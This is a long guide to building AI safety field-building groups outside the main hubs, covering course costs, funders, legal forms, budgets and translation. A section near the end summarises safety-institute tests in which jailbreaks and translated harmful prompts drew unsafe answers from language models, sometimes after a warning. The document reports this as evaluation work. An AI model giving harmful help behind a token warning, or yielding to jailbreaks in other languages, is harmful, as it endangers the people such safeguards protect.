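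The table uses the same conversion rate for the bootcamp and the online course, so the bootcamp inevitably looks worse, because a place costs about three times as much. To match BlueDot's cost per conversion, the bootcamp would need about 90% of participants to enter the field, which is unrealistic. It would need only about 17%, or three or four people per bootcamp, to match BlueDot's cost per additional conversion. EffiSciences' estimate of 3.7 full-time equivalents per bootcamp would be just enough, if that work turned into jobs.

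The €30,000 figure for a bootcamp probably leaves out the two permanent staff. If each staff member cost €60,000 a year, together they would add €10,000 to each of 12 bootcamps a year. Many participants have also taken a course such as BlueDot's beforehand, so both programs may count the same conversion, which would make the bootcamp's cost per conversion look lower than it is.

Selection also makes the comparison harder. ML4Good's interviewers care most about motivation and plans, and applicants who are strong on both are the most likely to enter the field on their own. A bootcamp full of them will have a high conversion rate but may add little to the field. An organizer choosing between a student who has already applied to three fellowships and an engineer who has just become curious should give some weight to the engineer having no other way in.

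### Local courses and global ones

BlueDot's course is available online, so a founder in Riga or Porto might reasonably ask why anyone should run another. BlueDot has better materials than a new group could write, trained facilitators, and software that handles most of the administration. Running the logistics of one course took a staff member three months in 2022, but by 2024 it took about a fifth of one person's time. A volunteer group would waste effort trying to match this and wouldn't succeed.

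But BlueDot turns many people away. In early 2025 it was accepting 28% of applicants to its technical course and 47% to its governance course, and its staff acknowledged rejecting people they would have been glad to have. AI Safety Hungary's online course took in some of these rejected applicants and others who had missed BlueDot's deadline. A local organizer can also keep meeting participants after the course ends, and knows which professor might supervise their thesis.

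It is less certain whether local courses reach people whom BlueDot would miss. AIS Collab Germany reported that about half of its participants in the winter of 2023, and a quarter the following summer, would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. Only 18 people answered the winter survey and 8 the summer one, so the summer figure represents about two people.

Most new groups do better to send people to BlueDot for the teaching and spend their own time on regular meetings, introductions and projects. A local course makes sense once there are enough rejected or hesitant applicants to fill a discussion group, and someone who can lead it well. Even then, professionals would be better off with BlueDot if everyone else in the group is an undergraduate. A 45-year-old lawyer in that position will probably not come back.

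Groups can also share the work. In AI Safety Collab, which grew from the German course, local groups recruit participants and lead discussions while a central team provides materials and organizes the program. In spring 2025, it placed 236 people from more than 30 countries in discussion groups.

### ENAIS, national groups and visiting organizers

AI Safety Collab is now the main program of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). European researchers and field-builders founded the network in 2023 because groups in different countries knew little about each other's work. At its launch, ENAIS planned to connect researchers with collaborators and officials, share event news, support new communities and shared offices, and help independent researchers find funding and a legal employer. It also considered distributing grants. A board of temporary volunteers ran the network until it could fund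 permanent staff.

ENAIS has carried out the less expensive parts of this plan. By late 2024 it had a directory, a newsletter and a regular 25-minute call for European field-builders, announced in ENAIS's *There are now monthly coordination calls*. In 2025 it added a more advanced course on AI policy. It also tried to start groups in the Netherlands and Brussels. According to Gaspar's *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, Brussels had several think tanks working on AI safety but no community group with paid staff.

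ENAIS has remained short of money and staff. In October 2025, it was looking for a part-time executive director who would also have to raise funds for new projects. It said that AI Safety Collab had reached thousands of participants, though the three rounds with published figures had about 360 in total. It could not afford to pay facilitators for the winter 2026 round. Three years after its launch, ENAIS was useful for coordinating courses and contacts, but far from the support organization its founders had described. A new group could join its calls and use its courses, but would do better to look elsewhere for money.

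A national group can do more for people in its own country. AI Safety Hungary runs an eight-week course with an optional four-week project, and uses AI Safety Collab for much of the organization. Safe AI Germany works on a larger scale. Manifund's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* describes a policy event for about 230 people at which Safe AI Germany planned to present projects from its own incubator. The two groups can serve as models for different stages, because a course needs a few committed volunteers, while an incubator needs people who can judge and support other people's projects.

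ENAIS offers advice and, in some cases, hands-on help to people starting a national or city group. It prefers founders who might eventually spend at least 20 hours a week on the work, and especially wants experienced professionals, who find it easier to attract other experienced professionals. This approach relies on a founder coming forward.

The founder of an AI safety center in Lisbon has proposed that experienced organizers move to a city without a community for three to six months, find a local person to lead a new group, set it up together and then advise from a distance. The local leader would own the project from the start and could receive a salary. The approach has some precedent, since people from abroad started the centers in Lisbon and Singapore. The proposal names Estonia and Romania as the most likely places to start among the EU countries without a community. The goal is at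 least four new centers in a year, each with ten course graduates and five people who go on to fellowships or jobs.

One critic replied that a center depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that expanding the advice available to existing groups would achieve the same thing. That is probably right where a capable local founder already exists. Where there is none, a visitor can search for one in person, which ENAIS cannot do through a monthly call. But a local leader good enough to run the center alone after the visitor leaves will also get job offers from London, and three to six months is a short time to find both a leader and a successor. A funder could reasonably test the idea in one or two cities, and should pay the local leader's salary until well after the visit ends.

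### Signs that a group is in trouble

Many groups depend on one person. *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection*, about a two-week bootcamp in Finland, shows how fragile this can be. The organizer had prepared for every other participant to drop out, and had decided that the bootcamp would count as a success if the organizer alone went on to work in AI safety. That determination got the bootcamp started, but it isn't a plan for running a second one. Warning signs are that meetings stop whenever the organizer travels, or that nobody else has ever led a session or has access to the mailing list. The organizer should let someone else run a whole event within the first few months, while a failure would still do little damage.

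A group may also train more people than the field can employ. Its best graduates then take another course, apply for another fellowship or return as teaching assistants, which makes the group appear to be thriving from the outside. EffiSciences noticed this problem within its first year and planned its own internships in response, but few groups can afford to do that. Before running a second bootcamp, organizers should be able to name places where its graduates could realistically apply, including ordinary employers such as a ministry or a university laboratory. If they can name only MATS and two organizations in London, they would do better to spend the money on one supervised position.

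Attendance is the easiest thing to count and to mistake for success. AI Safety Atlas, whose free textbook many of these courses use, lists attending 80% of sessions among the usual requirements for a certificate. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what participants do afterwards. Funders should be suspicious of reports that give the number of people reached, or the share who would recommend the course, but don't name where participants went on to work.

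Follow-up surveys can mislead too, because people with good news are more likely to answer. *Where do MATS alumni go?* gives this warning about a 2025 survey with 123 responses, and the problem is much worse for a local group with eight. But small groups are easier to track. An organizer with 30 graduates can write down everyone's plans on the first day and look up all 30 people two years later in an afternoon.

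## Paying for an organization

Volunteers can run a course or a reading group for years, but a group that employs people needs a payroll, a legal form and someone willing to fund it again next year. Most new groups start with unpaid work, then rely on small grants that arrive within weeks, and approach a large philanthropic funder once they have work to show. Public money, contracts, local donations and earned income tend to come later.

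### Volunteers and first grants

PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, organized in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026. That figure excludes most of the labor. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had previously worked full time for the movement for two years without pay. Even at $50,000 a year, his salary would have added $100,000. Unpaid work favors founders with savings and hides the organization's full cost until someone has to replace them.

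A first grant often comes from a regrantor, someone who chooses how to spend a budget provided by a funding platform. Manifund has run such a program since 2023. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants between spring 2025 and June 2026, totaling $2.0 million and averaging about $14,000. Safe AI Germany got $5,000, and two grants totaling about $5,000 paid for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference.

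Larger sums are possible. Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, received $150,000 in April 2026 from one regrantor, Joel Becker of the Berkeley evaluation group METR. Becker already knew the founder's work and relied heavily on colleagues' opinions. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that regrantors notice projects professional grantmakers miss, because everyone's contacts and location limit what they see. Regrantors have the same limits, so a founder whom nobody in Berkeley has met starts at a disadvantage.

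A grantmaker that approves of a group can also fund only part of its need, as happened to SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its leaders estimated that they could use more than €2 million, according to its Manifund grant page. The next $300,000 would pay for machine-learning researchers, research assistants, more hours from part-time senior staff and a salary for the executive director, who had been living on other grants.

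The regrantor, Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, worried that SaferAI's leaders were inexperienced and that working on standards, company ratings and policy advice at once would overstretch them. According to the grant page, most of the experienced staff came from neighboring fields such as aviation standards, and AI companies were lobbying hard against the kind of rules SaferAI wanted. SaferAI planned to try a narrower focus over the following six months.

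Gleave would gladly have funded the whole $300,000, but had only about $125,000 left and kept some of it for smaller projects. SaferAI got most of that $125,000, which was no more than about two-fifths of the $300,000. The limited budget reduced the grant much more than the doubts did. Founders should ask a regrantor early how much money is left, and shouldn't take a small grant as a judgment of their work.

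Groups can also apply directly to funds. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists these programs as open at the start of November 2026:

| Program | Grant size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund | Mostly $25,000–150,000 | About a week |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–200,000 over 6–12 months | About 4 weeks |
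| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First response within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000–150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building | From small individual grants to multi-year support | Usually within 3 months |

BlueDot's Rapid Grants probably suit the newest groups best, since they cover events, community work and travel, and the application takes about 15 minutes. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the Berlin-based GTR fund, to be spent over three to seven years. The fund asks for a proposal of one to three pages, and its foundation has already supported Safe AI Germany and the KIRA Center.

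### A large philanthropic grant

Coefficient Giving put about $409 million into AI safety in 2025 and expected to give around $1 billion in 2026. New communities mostly deal with its capacity-building team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025 with 11 staff. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications for training programs, events, media, shared offices and local groups such as AI Safety Tokyo. The program does not normally pay for research itself.

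Probably only a small share of the team's money goes outside the United States and Britain, though the amount is unclear, partly because grantees may spend it in a different country from the one where they are registered. The team's biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), all in the hubs. ML4Good is one of the larger recipients with most of its work elsewhere. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, lists $954,911 for ML4Good's bootcamps and $25.6 million for BlueDot in June 2025. Including its January grant, ML4Good received about $1.1 million that year, or about 0.7% of what the team gave away. LISA received $1.65 million in a single grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*.

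A good group can wait a long time for such a grant. Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, gives several reasons in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Staff may have no time to review a renewal, or to check whether a group they funded recently could now use more money. They may also think that a group does useful work but that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

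Muehlhauser's team now spends more time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, and closed an open call to make time for this. A Coefficient call for AI governance projects with a January 2026 deadline had offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with no geographic restrictions, according to the listing *Request for Proposals*. A founder in Jakarta can answer an open call but is much less likely to be on a recruiter's list. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, partly makes up for this by letting anyone propose a new organization, with funding from $200,000.

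Some funders specifically support work outside the hubs. The Astralis Foundation, which has entities in Britain and Sweden, funds work in Europe and Asia, including the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute in Geneva. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026 but doesn't accept unsolicited applications. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic planned to donate up to $100 million across its causes and doesn't answer most proposals. For both, an introduction from an existing grantee would probably help more than a polished proposal.

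### Public money, local donors and earned income

Public research money usually goes to universities and established institutes, so a new group needs an academic partner. The money also tends to stay within national borders. AI Forge, an American government program, pays about $1.5 million for a year's research, but only US universities can apply. Education budgets can be easier for a small group to use, as ML4Good found with Erasmus+. Research calls, including private ones, are often slow. Schmidt Sciences, an American foundation, closed two AI safety calls in May 2026 and promised decisions that summer, but had announced no recipients by November.

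Government contracts are a newer possibility. According to Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, the AI Office and the British and American institutes have to subcontract or rely on outside experts to fulfill their basic mandates. The European Commission already hires outside evaluators. A contract pays for a defined piece of work, often after delivery, and bidders may have to prove that their finances are sound, so a three-person group will usually do better as a subcontractor. In France and Singapore, existing public research bodies took on the role of safety institute and are the obvious partners.

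European foundations also pool money for work on AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports €13.6 million in grants since 2020, from 20 funders to organizations in 27 countries. The fund wants AI to serve the public and not only the powerful, so a safety group would have to show that its work, such as work on company accountability, fits that aim.

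Members can also fund an organization. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, and PauseAI Global calls it the first chapter able to sustain itself. A hundred members giving €10 a month each would bring in €12,000 a year, well short of a salary. Paying members may be more useful as evidence that local people want the organization to exist.

Earned income is usually smaller still. PauseAI sells merchandise, and other groups could charge companies for training or evaluations. These fees can pay salaries, but they are risky for a group that may later have to criticize its customers.

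### How legal form decides who can give

A group's legal form can prevent a donor who likes its work from funding it. American foundations normally have to establish that a foreign group is equivalent to a US charity or monitor how it spends the grant. Small donors care more about whether they can deduct the gift from their taxes, and the rules differ by country.

In France, two people can found an association under a 1901 law. Once registered, it can open a bank account, employ staff and receive grants. Donors get a tax reduction only if the association also meets the tax code's test of serving the general interest. An individual can then take 66% of a gift off their income tax, within limits, so a €100 gift costs €34.

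A Dutch foundation, or *stichting*, has a board but no members. Its donors can deduct gifts if it has ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for organizations that serve the public interest. PauseAI's foundation has had this status since its creation in February 2024. PauseAI Global's *Legal Information* explains that the foundation must publish information about itself and may not seek profit. Its board members are reimbursed for expenses but not paid, so a founder who wants a salary has to work for the board instead of sitting on it. The foundation may hold only as much capital as its planned activities reasonably require, so a board that wants to build a reserve should write down what the reserve is for.

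German groups usually register as an association or as a charitable limited company (gGmbH), the form used by the foundation behind the GTR fund. The tax office then decides whether the group's purposes are charitable. In 2019, Germany's highest tax court held that influencing politics is not a charitable purpose in itself, and the campaign network Attac lost its charitable status as a result. A group that mainly teaches and does research therefore has a better chance of getting and keeping charitable status than one that mainly lobbies for regulation.

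A new group can put all this off by using a fiscal sponsor. The sponsor is legally responsible for the money, so it can refuse to pay for things. It also usually charges a percentage. Manifund asks donors to its regranting program to contribute 5%, and at that rate the fee on a $50,000 grant would be $2,500. An American sponsor can't give a French donor a French tax reduction, so a group that hopes for local donations will eventually need its own legal form.

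India makes it much harder to accept foreign money. Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), a nonprofit must register with the Home Ministry or get its prior permission before taking a donation from abroad. Registration normally requires a three-year record, but a younger group can seek permission for a particular donor and purpose. Amendments in 2020 limited administrative spending to 20% of foreign donations and banned recipients from passing the money on to other organizations. The ban rules out the usual solution of having an Indian fiscal sponsor receive a foreign grant and pass it on to the group. The law doesn't cover ordinary payment for services, so a new Indian group may find it easier to sell research or training to a foreign client than to accept a gift, though it should get legal advice first.

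Some Chinese projects can take donations only from Chinese citizens, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*.

### A budget for three people

The following illustrative budget is for a director, a researcher and an operations manager, in thousands of US dollars a year. It assumes that salaries in Prague are half those in London, and that employers' contributions add about 16% to pay in London and 34% in Prague.

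| Cost | London | Prague |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 230 | 115 |
| Employers' taxes and contributions | 37 | 39 |
| Three desks | 22 | 9 |
| Travel | 12 | 20 |
| Computing and software | 15 | 15 |
| Events and courses | 20 | 12 |
| Accounting, legal advice, insurance | 12 | 10 |
| Reserve for surprises (10%) | 35 | 22 |
| **Total** | **383** | **242** |

Salaries are 50% lower in Prague, but running an organization there costs only 37% less because computing costs the same everywhere, employers' contributions are higher in the Czech Republic, and staff have to travel further to meet funders and collaborators.

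The assumption about salaries matters most. When Gleave assessed small research grants in 2023 and 2024, junior independent researchers usually got $6,000 to $9,000 a month, and FAR.AI paid research engineers $80,000 to $175,000 a year. A good researcher in Prague can apply for remote jobs at those rates. If the group had to pay three-quarters of London salaries, its budget would rise to about $326,000 and the saving would shrink to 15%.

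Exchange rates can also upset the budget, and they can move quickly. Open Philanthropy converted its January 2025 grant to ML4Good at about $1.23 to the pound, and its March 2025 grant to LISA at about $1.30. A group with a fixed sum in dollars would have got nearly 6% fewer pounds in March than in January. In the Prague budget, a 10% fall in the dollar against the koruna would use up the entire reserve. The ML4Good and LISA grants were set in pounds, which left the risk with the funder, and a new group should ask for a grant set in its own currency.

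Renewal is a bigger risk. If a funder takes three months to decide, a group with a one-year grant has to reapply by the ninth month, with perhaps half a year of work to show. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, a group on one-year grants has a 51% chance of getting the three renewals it needs to last four years. A group on two-year grants needs only one renewal, so its chance is 80%. A group therefore gains more by asking for a second year than by asking for somewhat more money in the first.

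Some funders give warning before they stop funding a group. Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" of $582,000 to FABRIC, an education charity, to cover about a year of operations. A group cannot count on such warning. Three months' costs in the bank, about $55,000 in Prague or $87,000 in London, would at least give staff time to look for other work. PauseAI Global, whose money was due to run out in October 2026, needed $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team. With $1 million, it would have hired more staff, including a fundraiser, so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing".

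### Depending on one foreign funder

A dominant funder affects what groups do even without giving instructions, because founders propose what its calls cover. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building call covers courses but not normally research, so a group that wants to do research may start with a course because it can get money for one. Funders also make mistakes that their grantees cannot easily correct. Coefficient concedes in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to expand its technical safety funding, and that Good Ventures declines some promising grants, for instance to certain conservative policy groups.

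In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that funders can be tempted to treat grantees almost like subcontractors, and promises to stay open to grantees' better knowledge of local conditions. Staying open is harder while its teams are recruiting founders for projects they designed themselves. The letter also reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, with over $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures still provided most of the money.

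Opponents can also use a policy group's funding against it. A French minister who dislikes a group's criticism of Mistral can point out that an American billionaire funds the group, even if the billionaire had no part in the criticism. Secrecy makes such a charge more damaging because critics can guess at who the funders are. SaferAI told Manifund that it had several institutional and private funders but couldn't publish a detailed list.

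Groups often reply that their foreign grants come with no instructions. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Coefficient largely accepts the criticism. It thinks a group working on European policy benefits from funders who are identifiably European, and it advises other donors on giving directly instead of pooling their money. It also reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income from any single source. For such a group, each dollar from another donor can let it accept about one more from Good Ventures.

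The funders have also tried to remove conflicts of interest. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default donate their stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that they would have no financial interest in the outcome of their policy grants. Astralis takes no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. These measures address the suspicion that a donor wants to profit from regulation, but not the objection that foreigners are paying to influence a country's laws.

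A long list of funders doesn't guarantee independence either. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund. Coefficient has given BlueDot $25.6 million. A group with grants from Coefficient, BlueDot and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could therefore still depend mostly on one fortune.

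A group can make its independence easier to check by publishing who pays it and how much, and by giving control to a local board. It can use foreign grants for courses and research and save local money for policy work, where the source of funding matters most. For the Prague group, the director's salary and contributions might come to $60,000. A hundred members at €10 a month would cover about a fifth of that, so the group would still need a Czech foundation or a few wealthy local donors.

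## Working in other languages and cultures

Someone joining AI safety from Warsaw or São Paulo has to work mostly in English. The main papers and forums are in English, and so are most fellowship applications, interviews and conference conversations where people hear about jobs. Even CeSIA, the French safety center, advertised three jobs in May 2026 with the note "French not necessary". Newcomers who speak good English still meet unfamiliar jargon and priorities they may not share.

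### What a second language costs

The most detailed figures come from environmental science. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 908 researchers of eight nationalities who had each published at least one first-author paper in English. It grouped the nationalities by average English proficiency, counting Spaniards, Bolivians and Ukrainians as moderate and Japanese, Nepalis and Bangladeshis as low. The table covers researchers with only one English paper, except for the row on talks, which covers all career stages.

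| | Native speakers | Moderate proficiency | Low proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a paper | Baseline | 47% more | 91% more |
| Time to write a paper | Baseline | 51% more | 30% more |
| Time to prepare a talk | Baseline | 94% more | 38% more |
| Have had a paper rejected because of their English | 14% | 38% | 36% |

Respondents estimated these times themselves. They also estimated how long the same reading and writing would take in their first language. By those estimates, non-native English speakers were faster than native speakers, so the extra time seems to come from working in English. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

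The survey excluded people who had already left research because of difficulties with English, so the full burden is probably greater. But language models have made reading and writing in English much easier since 2023.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable survey in AI safety. Safety applicants may have less trouble with writing than these scientists did and more with speaking, since programs such as ML4Good interview their candidates. An interview in English partly measures how well the candidate speaks English. Organizers can reduce this effect by sending the questions a day ahead, or by having a local colleague interview applicants in their own language.

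*The privilege of native English speakers*, by a French co-director of EA Switzerland, argues that listeners and funders mistake fluency for competence. One reader replied that communicating in English is among the most important skills in most of these jobs, so native speakers will hold more of them. Another doubted that English matters more in these jobs than it does for academics or startup founders, who seem to be a more diverse group. How much English matters depends on the job. A researcher writing for an international audience needs good English, but an adviser to a Polish ministry needs good Polish, which an interview in English won't test.

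Using AI to improve one's English can also backfire. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion about AI alignment, requires authors to put text in a labeled block if a language model has substantially rewritten it. It also automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. It allows light corrections, but writers can't be sure what counts as light. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a writer complains of losing a post after asking a model to review its grammar and phrasing. The Effective Altruism Forum is more lenient. Since July 2026 it has labeled posts according to how much AI writing a detector finds, and it recommends that non-native speakers ask a model to point out grammatical mistakes, then fix the mistakes themselves. That is probably the safest approach on both forums.

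### Cultural barriers

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the related rationalist community, which is interested in reasoning better. Members say they are "updating" when new evidence changes their estimate, and taking the "outside view" when they judge a case by how similar cases turned out. *Native languages in the EA community* describes newcomers who misuse such terms while trying to make a point, and listeners who then decide the newcomers aren't worth talking to. The essay is mostly about people from outside science and engineering, so native English speakers, such as a lawyer from London, can have this problem too.

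The idea of existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, may be stranger than the jargon. An official who deals with fraud and unemployment may see it as science fiction or an attempt to distract from those problems. Local priorities are often more immediate. In 2025, Kenya's safety institute wrote its own tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international test. Singapore AISI reports that more than 350 people in nine countries tested language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages in late 2024. Elsewhere, the main concern may be police surveillance or the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies.

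University researchers also have weak incentives to join. Promotion usually depends on papers in recognized journals and conferences, but much safety work appears elsewhere. Writing for a local audience may not count either. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* found that early and mid-career non-native English speakers published more papers than native speakers once papers in other languages were included. A safety group is more likely to attract a professor if it offers help with work the university rewards, such as a coauthor for a conference paper or a good thesis student.

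Organizers disagree about how far to adapt the message to such people. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* that communities should rework a general list of AI harms in their own terms, not just translate it. Their example is education. Schools accept more surveillance than the rest of society, and teachers share sensitive information with parents, so a general definition of privacy harm fits schools badly.

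The opposing worry is dilution. An engineer who replied to *Native languages in the EA community* thought that effective altruism owed its success to a style of thinking close to science and engineering, and that growth would be pointless if it made the movement indistinguishable from mainstream charity. A safety group could become diluted in a similar way if it attracts people with talks on biased hiring software and never discusses the loss of human control over AI. It might do useful work, but existing digital rights groups could do the same work better.

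When organizers adapt a course to a local culture, changing the examples is less risky than changing the conclusions. A course in Nairobi could start with AI-assisted fraud, which leads naturally to the question of what an AI agent might do with access to a bank account. If participants can't explain by the last session how people might lose control of advanced AI, or can't give the best objection to that argument, the organizers have adapted the course too much.

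### Translating terms and courses

Translating papers for technical researchers does little good, because they will have to read English anyway. Translation helps officials, journalists and lawyers more, and they mostly need short texts, such as a two-page introduction and a summary of the group's proposals. A beginners' course can follow once someone can lead discussions in the language. The course should give technical terms in both English and the local language, because participants who continue will need both.

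A first-draft translation now costs almost nothing. *Translating everything with LLMs* describes using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, to translate a long essay on AI policy into 17 languages for about $45, or less than $3 per language. Native readers found the Polish version quite readable, the French accurate but soulless, and the Greek accurate but unlike anything a Greek person would write. Newer models translate better, but they still have to choose between competing translations of a term.

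"Alignment" has no single agreed translation in Polish. Claude translated it as *wyrównanie*, which means leveling or evening out. Polish effective altruists had already debated the term at length and settled on *dostosowywanie*, which means making something suitable for a purpose. A Polish government document used *wychowywanie*, which normally means raising a child, and Polish Wikipedia used *zgodność*, or compliance. In Dutch, Claude kept the English word.

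"Safety" and "security" cause the opposite problem, because Polish (*bezpieczeństwo*) and Dutch (*veiligheid*) each normally have one word for both. The table shows the sentence "AI safety requires both alignment and security" in each language.

| | Polish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Literal version | Bezpieczeństwo AI wymaga zarówno wyrównania, jak i bezpieczeństwa. | AI-veiligheid vereist zowel alignment als veiligheid. |
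| Meaning to a reader | AI safety requires both leveling and safety. | AI safety requires both "alignment" and safety. |
| Better version | Bezpieczeństwo AI wymaga zarówno dostosowywania modeli do ludzkich zamiarów, jak i ochrony przed włamaniami. | AI-veiligheid vereist dat een model doet wat mensen bedoelen en dat het goed beveiligd is. |
| Meaning to a reader | AI safety requires both adapting models to human intentions and protection against break-ins. | AI safety requires that a model does what people intend and that it is well secured. |

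The literal translations are circular. The better ones replace "security" with the specific danger or protection, and explain alignment instead of just naming it. Dutch specialists would understand the English word "alignment", but a member of parliament probably wouldn't.

When a language uses the same word for safety and security, translation can also hide political changes. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a literal Polish translation of the name would have stayed the same. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but their meanings vary by field. *Sûreté* refers to preventing accidents in nuclear power, but to preventing attacks in aviation.

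Local groups should agree on a glossary early and, where possible, use words that people already search for. *Japanese translation of AI safety terms* lists the terms used in the Japanese edition of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, *Superintelligence*, to make Japanese discussions of the subject easier to find online.

Machine translation alone is good enough for event announcements, routine correspondence and getting the gist of a text. A fluent speaker should check anything that readers will study closely or act on, such as course exercises or a proposed amendment to a law. Bilingual readers can miss mistakes because they unconsciously correct them, so a commenter on *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content?* suggests also showing the translation to people who speak no English and don't know that it is a translation.

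Sometimes it is better to write something new than to translate. The essay that Claude translated redefines AGI, which usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. This works in French, where the three words have the same initials, but in Polish the initials are AOI. A Polish writer would make the argument without the acronym, and could use Polish laws and companies as examples.

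### The institutes' joint tests

Language also affects how safely AI models behave. The international network of AI safety institutes examined this in a joint exercise, led by Singapore, that ended in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. The institutes translated all or some of 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

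Singapore then ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its judgments. They rated 85% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though every language was within about 10 to 15% of English. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

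Jailbreaks were the biggest weakness. In Japan's results, they succeeded against one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The AI judge was also unreliable, disagreeing with people about 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Answers often began with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge detected only the warning.

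The main results come from a single run with few annotators per language, and both models are now old. The comments from local speakers are still useful, because they describe problems that a better translation would not fix:

- In Farsi, the models often refused politely and indirectly. The judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of an answer. It also missed a reply that refused to reveal defense secrets but recommended sharing such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers.
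- In Cantonese, the models rarely answered fully in the language. One replied in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time. The annotator, who was judging by Canadian law, also pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing, since the copyright had expired in Canada.
- In Kiswahili, the judge failed to recognize a refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

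The network's next exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a bank's website. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two agents behaved safely in only 46% and 23% of tasks on average, with no consistent advantage for English. Translation caused some failures. For example, if a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool's code, the tool could stop working, which made it hard to tell whether the agent would have acted safely. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

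Local speakers had limited control over these tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that Kenya's role grew from checking answers in the first exercise to writing tasks in the second, but they found no record of Kenya running a model in either. They found no record of Canada doing so either, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain this. They also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Only two reached a high degree of independence, and in both the African team controlled the design, funding and computing power. When a foreign partner invites a group to translate a test, the group should therefore also ask to run part of it and publish its own analysis.

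Small groups can also run tests themselves. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that took about two hours on an ordinary computer, using a small open-weight model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 versions translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software translated the prompts and judged the answers. Since the institutes found AI judges unreliable in several languages, including Hindi and Swahili, native speakers would need to check the answers before anyone relied on the result.

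As a first project, a university group could take the institutes' public prompts, rewrite them with local names, laws and slang, and run them on a current open-weight model. Two people should then judge each answer without seeing the AI judge's verdict. At two minutes an answer, a full set of 699 would take each person about 23 hours.

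## Keeping people, sending them abroad or employing them remotely

If a group trains people well, some of them will get offers from elsewhere. They can move to a hub, take a local job, or work remotely for an employer abroad. Many people do two or three of these in turn, and a good organizer helps with all of them.

### What happens to people who leave and places they leave

Some of the best evidence on migration comes from mathematicians, because the International Mathematical Olympiad measures their ability before they emigrate. Agarwal and Gaulé's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) follows about 4,700 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Those from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than people from high-income countries with the same score.

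In *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (2023), Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues compared medalists by where they lived. Medalists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those elsewhere, after allowing for their teenage scores. Many from developing countries couldn't afford to study abroad. The researchers estimated that removing this obstacle could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42%.

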